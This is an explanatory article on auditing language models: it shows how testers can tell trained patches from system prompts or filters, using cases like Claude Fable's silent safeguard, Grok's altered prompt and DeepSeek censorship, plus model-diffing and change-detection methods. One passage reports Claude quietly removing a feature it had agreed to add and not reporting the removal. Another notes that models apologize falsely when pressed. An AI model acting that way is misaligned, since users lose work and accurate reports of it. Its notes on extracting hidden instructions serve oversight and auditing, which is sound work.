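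The answer without the hedge is also worth reading, because a model that is carefully balanced by default can be very one-sided once it drops its caveats. In heavily Republican districts, GPT still picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 cases. This preference could come from the initial training text, post-training or the sources the model found online, so it is not evidence of a patch by itself.

### Other reasons a model might refuse

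At least four things other than a patch could explain why a hedge remains after a tester asks the model to remove it. Each predicts something different that the tester can check.

| Explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| The hedge corrects an error | The model drops the hedge once the user fixes the error |
| A general safety rule applies | The same kind of warning survives on other topics with the same risk |
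| The system prompt requires the hedge | The hedge weakens or disappears where that prompt doesn't apply |
| The model ignores editing requests | Neutral sentences survive too, on every topic |
| The developer patched the topic | The hedge survives on this topic only, even in accurate and harmless texts |

A model that refuses to delete a correction may be behaving well. Suppose the paragraph claims that Ostrey loses half its parcels, and the hedge gives the true figure of 2 percent. The model should keep the hedge, because deleting it would leave the false claim uncorrected. The tester can avoid such cases by using only claims that are well supported for both carriers, for example by official delivery statistics.

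In the invented example, the results for the neutral sentence rule out a model that ignores editing requests. A general safety rule is also unlikely, because the model nearly always removed the hedges from criticism of Pellam, which carries the same risks. The test shows that the hedge is hard to remove and specific to Ostrey, but not why, since an instruction in a system prompt or a strong association from the initial training text could produce the same table.

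### Medical disclaimers and statements about consciousness

Medical disclaimers are a hard case because a reasonable general rule does call for them. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet about a blood-pressure drug and the model won't delete the advice to see a doctor before stopping it. The tester should repeat the request for several drugs with the same official warnings, always as the same kind of user. If the model keeps the advice for all of them, the general rule explains the refusal. If it keeps the advice for only one, the tester still needs to check for a recent safety notice about that drug.

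Varying who the user is can also help. If the model deletes the advice for a pharmacist but not for a patient, a rule about who is at risk explains this better than a patch about the drug does.

Some medical hedges have a documented cause in the system prompt. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic updated the claude.ai system prompt to emphasize that Claude cannot diagnose mental health conditions and should direct people to licensed professionals. If a claude.ai user can't get Claude to drop a sentence like this, the instruction is probably the reason.

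Statements about AI consciousness are harder still. A chat model asked what it is like to be itself may answer that it is only a language model and has no feelings. *As a Language Model* (2026) links these disclaimers to the chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In eight models, adding the template made the disclaimers more common and removing it made them less common. In three models, the researchers also strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with the disclaimers, which raised their rate from 52 to 70 percent. Removing the pattern lowered the rate to 25 percent.

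This suggests that the disclaimers are at least partly a feature of how models talk when they act as assistants. But all the prompts were about the model itself, so the results don't show whether developers had also made a narrow patch by training specifically on questions about feelings.

Opposite sides of the same question make a better comparison than two different topics, because closely matched topics are hard to find. The evidence about whether octopuses have experiences, for example, is very different from the evidence about language models. A tester can write one essay arguing that language models probably have experiences and another arguing that they probably don't, and submit each for copyediting. If the model adds a disclaimer only to the first, a general habit of caution is a poor explanation.

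The model may still be correcting what it has learned to treat as an error. The tester can check a correction about late parcels against statistics, but the facts about consciousness are disputed, so the tester cannot fully rule out this rival explanation there.

### Scoring the answers

When there are thousands of answers, another model usually decides which sentences are hedges. Keyword searches work for stock phrases about being an AI. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* relied largely on them to find disclaimers, along with manual review. They are useless for hedges without stock wording, such as a sentence about satisfied customers.

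Frank's study of Chinese censorship shows that AI judges can greatly overcount evasive answers. A human rater and several AI judges sorted the same 96 answers into categories. The human classed 16 percent as politically evasive, compared with 32 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human agreed with only 14 of Gemini's 43 evasive labels. Most of the other 29 answers were partly factual or generic filler, and the human considered about six of them accurate. Frank had altered the models' internals for about two-thirds of the 96 answers, so the error rates could be different for answers from unaltered models.

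The effect on a comparison depends on whether the judge makes the same errors on both topics. If p is the true hedge rate, the judge will report approximately:

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here s is the share of real hedges that the judge catches, and f is the share of hedge-free answers that it wrongly flags. If we treat the human's labels as correct, Gemini caught 14 of about 15 evasive answers and wrongly flagged 29 of the other 81, so s is about 0.93 and f about 0.36.

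With those values, true hedge rates of 40 percent for Ostrey and 10 percent for Pellam would be measured as 59 and 42 percent, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 17. Error rates that differ between carriers are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the true rate is 10 percent for both carriers, but the judge wrongly flags 36 percent of hedge-free answers about Ostrey and only 5 percent of those about Pellam. The measured rates would be 42 and 14 percent, a 28-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

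This is a realistic worry, because how much the judges disagreed in Frank's study varied by topic. They agreed almost perfectly about answers on Tiananmen but split two or three ways about those on the Uyghurs. Some models also refused to classify political answers, which could leave more gaps in the data for one topic than for the other.

High agreement between two AI judges is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85 percent. But most pairs were even-handed, and two judges who each approved 90 percent of pairs at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Across the six models, the two judges' scores also matched less closely for opposing perspectives than for even-handedness or refusals.

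*Measuring political bias in Claude* explains in its appendix that some of the disagreement between GPT-5 and Claude as judges was about hedges. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them merely acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs down. An answer that only hedges can therefore pass or fail depending on the judge.

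People also have trouble with this. When two raters coded 128 answers in Chinese for Frank, they agreed perfectly about refusals but only modestly about evasion, with a score of 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

A tester can reduce the risk by replacing the carriers' names with "the company" before the judge sees the answers, and by having people check a sample from each topic separately. The later steps of the removal test require less judgment because the tester knows exactly which text should come back. An ordinary file comparison will find every sentence the model kept or added, and someone then has to read only those sentences.

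## Training, instructions or filters: locating the cause

A hedge about Ostrey that stays in the answers despite every request to delete it could come from the model's weights, a system prompt or a filter. The answers alone are often consistent with all three. In several public cases, though, the company later explained the cause, so we can check what an outsider could have worked out beforehand.

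### Alexa's missing override

In early September 2024, a viral video showed Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, giving reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but declining to give any for Donald Trump. Fox News reporters also got pro-Harris answers when they tried it.

Alexa's manual overrides replace its usual answer to certain requests with a fixed sentence. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, relying on one unnamed source familiar with the briefing, reported that Amazon told congressional staff its employees had written overrides for Trump and Joe Biden but not for Harris, because few users asked about her. Between July 21 and September 2, Alexa received 225 requests for reasons to vote for Harris and 14,000 for reasons to vote for Trump. Amazon added the missing override within two hours of the video's appearance.

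If this account is right, the asymmetry was real, but Alexa's answer about Trump was the exception and its answer about Harris was the default. Alexa also declined to promote Biden, which fits this account and is hard to explain as a bias toward Democrats. Under Amazon's explanation, Alexa would also have promoted other politicians whom users rarely asked about, including Republicans. Anyone could have checked this before Amazon extended the overrides to all candidates.

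The wording of Alexa's answers also suggests that two different mechanisms produced them. For Trump and Biden, Alexa gave the stock reply "I cannot provide content that promotes this specific political party or candidate." Its answers about Harris varied. One mentioned her plan to address racial injustice, and another her record as a prosecutor and her tough approach to crime.

The quick fix shows that Amazon could change the answer without retraining anything. It doesn't rule out training as the cause, because an override can also cover up a bias the model learned in training.

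### The name that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It would begin an answer, reach the name and stop with an error message. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name. Several other names caused the same error, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Ars Technica reported that the names did not cause the error in OpenAI's API.

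Outsiders had good reasons to suspect a filter even before OpenAI commented. ChatGPT broke off mid-sentence, whereas a model that has learned to refuse normally writes a complete refusal. The API result also made a patch in the weights unlikely, provided the app and the API ran the same model.

A tester can check for this kind of filter by using the name where the person is irrelevant, such as in a spelling exercise. A filter that matches an exact string will stop the answer there too. A trained refusal usually depends more on meaning, though crude training could also make a model refuse because of the name alone. The tester can also ask a question whose answer contains the name, without typing the name. If ChatGPT still stops when it reaches the name, the filter must be checking answers, not only prompts.

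### An instruction that spread to every subject

On May 14, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about the genocide claims. She told the Associated Press that someone seemed to have hard-coded the response.

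xAI then announced that someone had changed Grok's system prompt early that morning without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Golbeck was right that the behavior was deliberate, but it came from an instruction and not from training.

The subject came up everywhere, which fits an instruction because the model reads its system prompt in every conversation, but excessive training can have the same effect. The sudden start doesn't settle the cause either, because a developer can train a model for weeks and then deploy it in a moment. That is probably what misled Gary Smith when GPT-3's answers improved overnight.

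To tell a new model from an edited system prompt, a tester can run the same set of unrelated prompts every day. New weights will probably change many answers slightly, including solutions to math problems and the phrasing of recipes. One added instruction should change fewer of them, unless it is as intrusive as the one added to Grok. This works only if the tester has answers from before the change.

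### Claude Fable's silent safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that it intended users not to notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original description from the system card. When Anthropic's software detected a request related to frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it would make Fable less effective without telling the user. Anthropic listed three possible methods:

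- With prompt modification, software changes the text that the model receives.
- With steering vectors, software adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes, which pushes its answers in a chosen direction.
- With parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the developer trains a small number of weights, often as an add-on that it can switch on for particular requests.

From outside, any of these methods could look exactly like a narrow patch. Fable would handle ordinary programming at full strength but do worse on one topic, answering in its own words and with no error message. The last method does include a narrow patch, because the added weights come from further training aimed at one topic, but a filter controls when they are used. Training and the filter would then both be part of the cause.

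Ready (2026) trains small models for his travel app. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, he wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about one of them, he couldn't tell whether Claude had made an ordinary mistake, the problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

A tester could do a little better with tasks that have checkable solutions. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports an Anthropic executive's claim that Fable scored 10 to 20 points higher than other leading models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. The tester could measure that lead on ordinary programming and again on AI development. Suppose Fable solves 70 percent of the ordinary tasks and Opus 55 percent, while both solve 55 percent of the AI development tasks. Detecting this 15-point difference-in-differences with 80 percent power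 would take about 330 independent attempts for each of the four combinations of model and task type. Even if the tester detected it, Fable might simply have no advantage in AI development, since we have no reason to expect a new model to improve equally at everything.

Random checks would have been nearly useless for detecting the safeguard, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A tester would need to sample about 10,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request, and would have no obvious way to recognize it.

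*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that one reason for hiding the safeguards is to make automated attacks harder. Attackers often use software that tries many prompts and learns from the ones that get through, and a visible block gives that software clear feedback. Hiding the block also removes that feedback for auditors and for users with harmless requests.

After an immediate backlash from AI researchers, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. According to the system card it revised on June 11, its apps now pass such requests to an Opus model and tell the user. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a category for the refusal. One commenter on the post about silent safeguards was then switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the math in a machine learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch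 without the notice.

Even a visible filter can mislead people who look only at scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent when evaluators counted safeguard refusals as failures. Someone who saw only the lower score might think Anthropic had trained away much of the model's scientific knowledge.

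A comparison with Claude Mythos 5 could show otherwise, because Mythos has the same weights as Fable but lacks some of the safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Few outsiders can run that comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations have to apply through verification programs for access to the current version of Mythos.

### The same complaint with other causes

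In November 2026, users again complained that Claude was sabotaging machine learning research. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a different explanation this time. Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson, said that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training, including kernel work (writing low-level code for AI chips). If Anthropic did this after the main training, it is a narrow patch that the developer has confirmed. A user who had noticed weak answers about kernels in both June and November could not have told from those answers that the explanation had changed.

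Arbus attributed some of the complaints to what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. Jake Kozloski, whose dating company wanted to match users by race, published what he described as logs of such a case. Claude apparently agreed to add a feature, then removed it without reporting the removal. Broader training against racial discrimination could also have contributed.

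A rule that a model writes for itself works like an instruction that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Arbus suggested asking Claude to review and remove such rules. A tester can also start a new session without the old notes. If the problem stays absent over repeated new sessions, a self-written rule is a better explanation than a limit in the weights.

Anthropic also said that overcaution is not specific to machine learning research and that it had seen the problem in models without the training changes, including Opus 5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If those models are overcautious equally often, the training changes are not needed to explain the problem. But the summary gives no rates, so the changes could still have made it worse.

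Some users treated Claude's admissions as proof of sabotage. The software developer Drew Breunig objected that models almost always apologize when users press them, even if the model made the right choice. During the May 2025 incident, Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to discuss the genocide claims, which was close to the truth. But a reader could not have told from the text alone that Grok's statement was more reliable than Claude's apologies.

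### DeepSeek's filters and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek is a useful case because it publishes its models' weights, so testers can study the models without its software. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, shows signs of censorship in the app, the API and the weights.

In the app, users saw answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre start to appear, then get replaced by a message that the subject was beyond the app's scope. A model can't delete text already on the screen, so other software must have removed the answers.

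For the API, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, collected 646 topics of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked R1 to comment on each one in Chinese. The results included several kinds of failure:

- Four requests produced an error with the message "Content Exists Risk".
- Eight produced an empty reply.
- In 72 cases, R1's visible reasoning was about the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords.

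The four errors clearly came from a filter. The empty replies may have too, but a server fault could also produce them. The 72 evasive answers are the hardest to interpret. R1 may have learned to reason about a subject and then avoid it in the answer, or a filter may have replaced the answer and left the reasoning unchanged. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's documentation doesn't explain whether any filter acts at that point.

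In one study, researchers gave a DeepSeek model's reasoning to V3, another DeepSeek model, to find out what answer it should have led to. This can reveal missing content, but not why it is missing, because V3 has had its own training, and if it ran behind the same API, the same filters could have affected it.

None of the 20 comparison topics produced a failure of any kind. But if the true rate of evasive answers on those topics had also been 11 percent, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in ten. The comparison topics were also not matched to the sensitive ones, because they were about events outside China, such as the wildfires on Maui.

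Running the model's weights outside DeepSeek's app gives more direct evidence. In January 2025, WIRED compared the app with a version hosted by Together AI and one running on WIRED's own computer. The versions outside the app avoided the most obvious blocks but kept some of the bias. TechCrunch found that a version hosted by Groq, a US chip company, answered a question about the Kent State shootings but not one about Tiananmen Square.

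DeepSeek's filters and system prompts don't apply to copies of the model on other companies' machines, so they can't explain the evasion that remained in those copies. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further on about 300 topics censored in China. By Perplexity's account, the new version answered questions that the original had evaded. If DeepSeek's filters alone had caused the evasion, retraining the weights should not have changed the answers.

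These results support the third premise for some of DeepSeek's refusals. They don't support the premise about aim, because any influence from state-scripted news in the initial training text would also be in the weights.

A tester running open weights should check exactly which model is running and read the full text it receives. Besides R1, DeepSeek released smaller models, which it made by training other companies' open models on R1's output, and people often run these under the R1 name. Some open models come with a chat template that inserts a default system prompt unless the user supplies one.

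### Error codes and stock phrases

A tester who can't download the weights can still learn something from the form of a refusal. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, collected 156,486 descriptions of political figures from 14 models, in up to six languages. About 3.3 percent were refusals, which they divided into three types:

| Type | How to recognize it | Assumed cause |
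|---|---|---|
| Error | The service returns a moderation error and no answer | A filter |
| Canned | The same refusal text appears in reply to several different prompts | A filter |
| Generated | The refusal is worded differently each time | Fine-tuning |

An error that gives a moderation reason is good evidence of a filter. The wording of a refusal is weaker evidence. A refusal that is identical every time may come from a filter, but a developer can also train the model to reproduce a fixed sentence or dictate that sentence in the system prompt. Varied wording doesn't rule out a filter, because a filter can use a second language model to write a new refusal each time.

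To investigate a stock refusal, a tester can request the answer in Portuguese or entirely in capital letters. A model that writes its own refusal will often use the requested language or capitals, while stored text will usually stay the same. If a refusal arrives much faster than the model can write a sentence of that length, the model probably didn't write it. Many APIs also report how much text the model produced, which the tester can compare with the length of the refusal.

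The most direct test is to switch the filter off. Google lets programmers turn off most of Gemini's safety filters, and Noels and colleagues used answers collected both with the filters off and with the default settings. However, they list a different version of Gemini for each condition, so any difference in the answers could come from the version rather than the filters. Running the same version with the filters on and off would rule this out.

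### One request by several routes

For a hedge, which usually comes with no error or stock phrase, the tester can send the same request by different routes. Suppose the model hedges about Pellam 10 percent of the time on every route. These invented rates for Ostrey show what to expect from three possible causes:

| Route | Patch in the weights | Instruction in the app only | Instruction or filter behind both app and API |
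|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Developer's API | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Same weights on the tester's machine | 40% | 10% | 10% |

If Ostrey's rate falls to 10 percent in the API, the app's instructions or filters are the likely cause. The tester should first check that the app and the API use the same version of the model. A patch could also take effect only when the app's system prompt contains certain wording.

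When the developer publishes that system prompt, as Anthropic does for some chats, the tester can copy it into the API request. If the hedge comes back, the prompt is at least part of the cause, and deleting one paragraph at a time may show which part is responsible. If it doesn't come back, the tester should suspect a filter or an unpublished instruction.

If the rate stays at 40 percent in the API, the app's own settings are not needed to explain it. The cause could still be anything behind the API, including a filter like the ones DeepSeek's and Moonshot's APIs had.

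Only the last row separates the weights from the developer's servers. A tester who rents the weights from another host gets nearly the same information, but that host can add its own filters and instructions. Hosts also sometimes compress models to save memory, which can slightly change the answers. Comparing the gap between Ostrey and Pellam on each host is therefore better than comparing Ostrey's rates alone.

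The tester should also use several accounts. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research group Forethought, points out that a company could apply a hidden change only to a particular demographic group, political party or person. A tester who wasn't a target would find nothing on any route.

### What closed weights leave open

Now suppose that Ostrey's developer keeps its weights secret. The hedge appears equally often in the app and the API, in fresh wording each time, and remains for months. At least four causes would fit:

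- a patch in the main weights
- a hidden instruction that the developer adds to every request
- a steering vector that the developer applies when Ostrey comes up
- added weights that a filter switches on for the same requests

Side effects of broader training could also explain the behavior. A tester can look for further clues, but each has another possible explanation. For example, a model asked to repeat everything above the user's message might reveal a hidden instruction, but it might also invent one. If it produces the same unusual text in many new conversations, a real instruction is more likely. Failure to extract an instruction is only weak evidence that none exists, because developers often tell models to keep their instructions private.

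Putting two tasks in one message can help detect a switch to a weaker model. The tester asks for criticism of Ostrey along with a difficult math problem, then repeats the test with Pellam. If the math gets worse only when the message mentions Ostrey, the service may be sending the whole message to a weaker model. But the test wouldn't detect a more selective intervention, such as Fable's original safeguard, which Anthropic expected to have minimal effect on anything except frontier AI development.

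Published training policies don't reveal the cause either. Forethought notes that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, already called for Claude to be open about any way it wasn't helping fully. The silent safeguard made the service do the opposite, though that aim hadn't changed. Forethought proposes that companies publish standards for the whole system as well as the model, and pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind. Employees could then point to a clear commitment if they saw the company break it.

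## Comparing one model version with another

Suppose Ostrey's developer still offers the March version of its model alongside the June version. A tester who finds the hedge in June can send the same requests to the March version. If that version treats Ostrey and Pellam alike, the hedge is new and is less likely to come from a habit left over from the initial training text. This comparison provides some of the best evidence an outsider can get about the fourth premise, that the developer aimed the training at Ostrey.

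### What an earlier version adds

These invented hedge rates come from three versions that share the same initial training:

| Version | Ostrey | Pellam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any post-training | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Chat model, March | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Chat model, June | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The gap grew between March and June. If the tester has already ruled out a new system prompt or filter, some training in those months probably caused the increase. If the gap had been 30 points in the first row too, the model would probably have learned the habit from newspaper stories, and post-training would only have left it in place. To detect the change between March and June, the tester needs about 63 answers for each combination of carrier and version.

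The first row is the hardest to measure because the tester has to give the model the opening of an article about late parcels, rather than ask for a paragraph, and count how often the continuation reassures the reader. Those rates aren't directly comparable with rates from chat answers, so it is safer to compare the gaps between carriers. Even a small gap in the first row can matter, because general training in caution could widen it.

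The tester should also compare the versions on other topics. If the June version also hedges more about banks, airlines and hospitals, the developer probably changed a general policy. If the hedging rate changed for only Ostrey out of fifty companies, broad training is a less likely explanation. Timing can provide a little more evidence. If Ostrey sued the developer in April, the developer had a motive to patch the model, but the June version's training data may also have included news about the lawsuit.

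Developers may also redo the initial training for a new version, and they don't always disclose this. In that case, the comparison still shows when the hedge appeared, but not whether it came from post-training or from the initial training text.

### When the earlier version is gone

Developers retire old models, often before a tester becomes suspicious. Without an earlier version, the tester can't tell whether a hedge has been there from the start. The tester can still compare answers across topics, but a habit left over from an earlier version and a recent patch can produce the same result.

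Stored answers can partly substitute for access to an old model version. Anyone who saved a hundred answers about each carrier in March can compare them with new ones, but only for the requests they sent then. Versions of open-weight models are easier to compare because old copies remain in circulation, and some developers also publish the model from before post-training.

A model can change while its version name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 API services from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks recorded the probabilities that each service reported for a single next word, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

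For services that don't report probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes looking for border inputs, which are prompts where the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs. On these prompts, a tiny change to the model can noticeably shift how often each output appears, so a tester can send the same few prompts regularly and watch for a shift. The method is as accurate as those that use probabilities and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method.

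A tester could use this kind of monitoring to detect that Ostrey's developer changed something on May 9. The change might be new training, different hardware, or a compressed copy of the same model. Neither method shows which topics the change affected.

### Looking for differences without a suspect

So far the tester has suspected Ostrey from the beginning. Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models or versions, and it can start without any suspicion. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only the models' answers. One of them relies on language models to do most of the work:

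1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. For each prompt, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the differences between the two answers and notes which model shows each property more strongly.
3. Software groups differences with similar meanings. It first replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" end up in the same group.
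4. Gemini summarizes each group as one hypothesis, such as "gives short and concise answers". The hypothesis is about whichever model most of the differences in the group named. The researchers discard a group if that model accounts for less than 65 percent of it.
5. A judge, again Gemini, checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. It sees both answers in random order and doesn't know which model should show the behavior.

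The other method passes both models' answers through a third model. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the third model's internal activity down into recognizable features, and the tester checks which features appear more often in one model's answers than in the other's. The tester needs access to the internals of the third model, but not of the two being compared.

The new prompts in the last step guard against hypotheses that fit only the answers that suggested them. For hypothesis h and prompt i, the judge's verdict J is 1 if the behavior is stronger in the expected model, −1 if it is stronger in the other, and 0 if the judge can't attribute it to either. With n prompts, two measures follow:

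frequency(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

Frequency measures how often the behavior comes up, and accuracy measures how reliably it points to the right model when it does. Earlier work combined the two into a single score, which in this notation is:

score(h) = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Kempf and colleagues show that very different behaviors can get the same score. A behavior that appears in 10 percent of cases and always points to the right model scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every case but points to the right model only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A narrow patch should look like the first, so anyone searching for patches should sort behaviors by accuracy and not dismiss rare ones.

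### Two successes and a failure

Kempf and colleagues first tried the methods on a version of Qwen that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Both methods found the problem. The hypothesis that the trained version "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had a frequency of 3.4 percent, or 17 of the 500 new prompts, and an accuracy of 100 percent. Guessing would name the right model all 17 times only about once in 131,000 attempts, but with so few cases the true accuracy could be as low as about 82 percent.

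This success is only limited evidence that narrow patches can be detected. Training on bad financial advice can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too, so there were many chances to notice the change in ordinary conversations. The language-model method also found that the trained version's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 496.

The second model was a version of Google's Gemma that researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. Both instead reported that the trained version gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. These differences were real side effects of the training.

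To find out why, Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the assumption appeared with suitable questions, such as what to wear to a wedding. They then had a language model rate the 1,000 WildChat prompts, and only 57 seemed likely to trigger the assumption. They collected 200 answers to each of these prompts from both the trained and the original version. In both versions, fewer than 7 percent of the answers assumed a female user, and the difference between versions wasn't significant. A larger check with 513 of the most suitable prompts, selected from almost 20,000, gave the same result.

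The judge, Gemini, was also part of the problem. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing "especially for women", but Gemini classified only one as assuming a female user. A hedge about Ostrey would usually be easier to recognize than an assumption about the user's gender, but a subtle change in tone might not be.

The last comparison was between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, neither with a planted behavior. Both methods found differences that Google hadn't documented. The newer preview release used tables in 13.9 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent, and formatted equations in 11.1 percent, up from 5.2 percent. A simple text search confirmed these figures, so they don't depend on a judge.

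These results fit the rule that the methods can't find a difference unless a prompt brings it out. Suppose one WildChat conversation in 10,000 asks for criticism of Ostrey. A sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one, and the grouping step needs several similar differences. A sample of 100,000 would include about ten. The June version would hedge in about four of them and the March version in one, and that difference would be easy to miss among thousands of formatting differences.

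A tester can instead write prompts that cover many companies or political topics. This helps if the prompts include the right topic, even if the tester doesn't know what form the patch takes. But if the tester already suspects a patch involving Ostrey, matched pairs are simpler and give a clearer answer.

### Sorting the prompts by topic

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares two models separately on each group of related prompts. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. Another language model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, then scores new answers from 0 to 100 by how well they fit that difference. The researchers apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the results.

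They report the strength of each difference as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 therefore means no detectable difference. They also calculate the AUC for prompts from the other groups.

Having both figures could help distinguish a patch from a general change. If the June version hedges only about Ostrey, the AUC should be high for the group of prompts about Ostrey and close to 0.5 for the rest. If the developer made the model more cautious about all companies, the AUC should be high for many groups.

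Pope and colleagues haven't tested the method on such a narrow change. In their main test, they instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, and repeated this with 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, even without the prompts written for that persona. But the personas affected answers on nearly every subject, with an average AUC of 0.94 within a group and 0.88 across groups. A patch limited to one company would leave far fewer clues.

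The results on real training show that the method can distinguish large changes from smaller ones. About 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test on one set of prompts after a Llama model was trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, compared with about 41 after an edit to a model's factual knowledge.

### Betting that the model has changed

A regulator may only want to check that a service still behaves like the version it approved. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test for this that needs only black-box access to both versions.

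The tester first chooses a way to score answers from 0 to 1, for example by how toxic they are. Both versions then answer the same prompts, one at a time. The test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each new pair of scores. If the versions behave alike, the bets are fair at best and the gambler has no way to get reliably richer. The gambler's wealth W after prompt t is:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(bₜ) − φ(b′ₜ)) / exp(ε)

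Here bₜ and b′ₜ are the scores of the old and new versions. φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier scores how to bet. ε sets how much change the tester will tolerate, and at zero any change counts. The tester declares a change when W reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For a 5 percent risk, the threshold is 20 dollars.

The test has two guarantees. If the behavior hasn't changed by more than the tolerance, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. This holds however long the test runs, so the tester can check after every answer and stop at any time. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking and stops at the first significant result. The second guarantee is that, under certain technical conditions, the test will eventually detect any change in the score larger than the tolerance.

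For Ostrey, the score could be 1 for an answer with a hedge and 0 for one without. Suppose the gambler's money grows by 40 percent whenever only the June version hedges, shrinks by 40 percent whenever only the March version does, and otherwise stays the same. If the hedge rate has risen from 10 to 40 percent, $1 grows to $20 after roughly 33 requests. The real test would take longer because the network first has to learn which way to bet.

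Richter and colleagues trained three models further to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered copies of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama copies closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time. Copies that had changed more took fewer prompts to detect, often only hundreds. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the test wrongly reported a difference less than 5 percent of the time.

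An alarm doesn't show which topic the change affects, because the test combines all prompts into a single running total. The tester must also choose what to score in advance, so a test that scores toxicity would miss a new hedge about parcels. Richter and colleagues say that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes.

Suppose 1 percent of the prompts are about Ostrey, and both versions hedge on 10 percent of the others. The overall hedge rate then rises from 10 to 10.3 percent, and even with the best possible bets the gambler would need about 120,000 prompts to detect the change. Testing each topic separately avoids this dilution, but the tester then has to correct for the number of topics.

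One of their results also gives a reason to be cautious about the fourth premise. They fine-tuned Llama on five groups of tasks that had nothing to do with making it toxic. The version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences became the most toxic, even more than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. A tester could have worked out exactly when the model changed and still been wrong about what the developer wanted.

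### What the internals reveal

Researchers who can inspect the internals of both versions can look for a narrow change without first finding a prompt that reveals it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that runs both versions on 10,000 random web texts, averages the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens, and translates that average into related words. Adding the difference to the model's activity while it writes also makes its answers resemble its finetuning data. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking responded to an unrelated request for a joke by writing about cakes.

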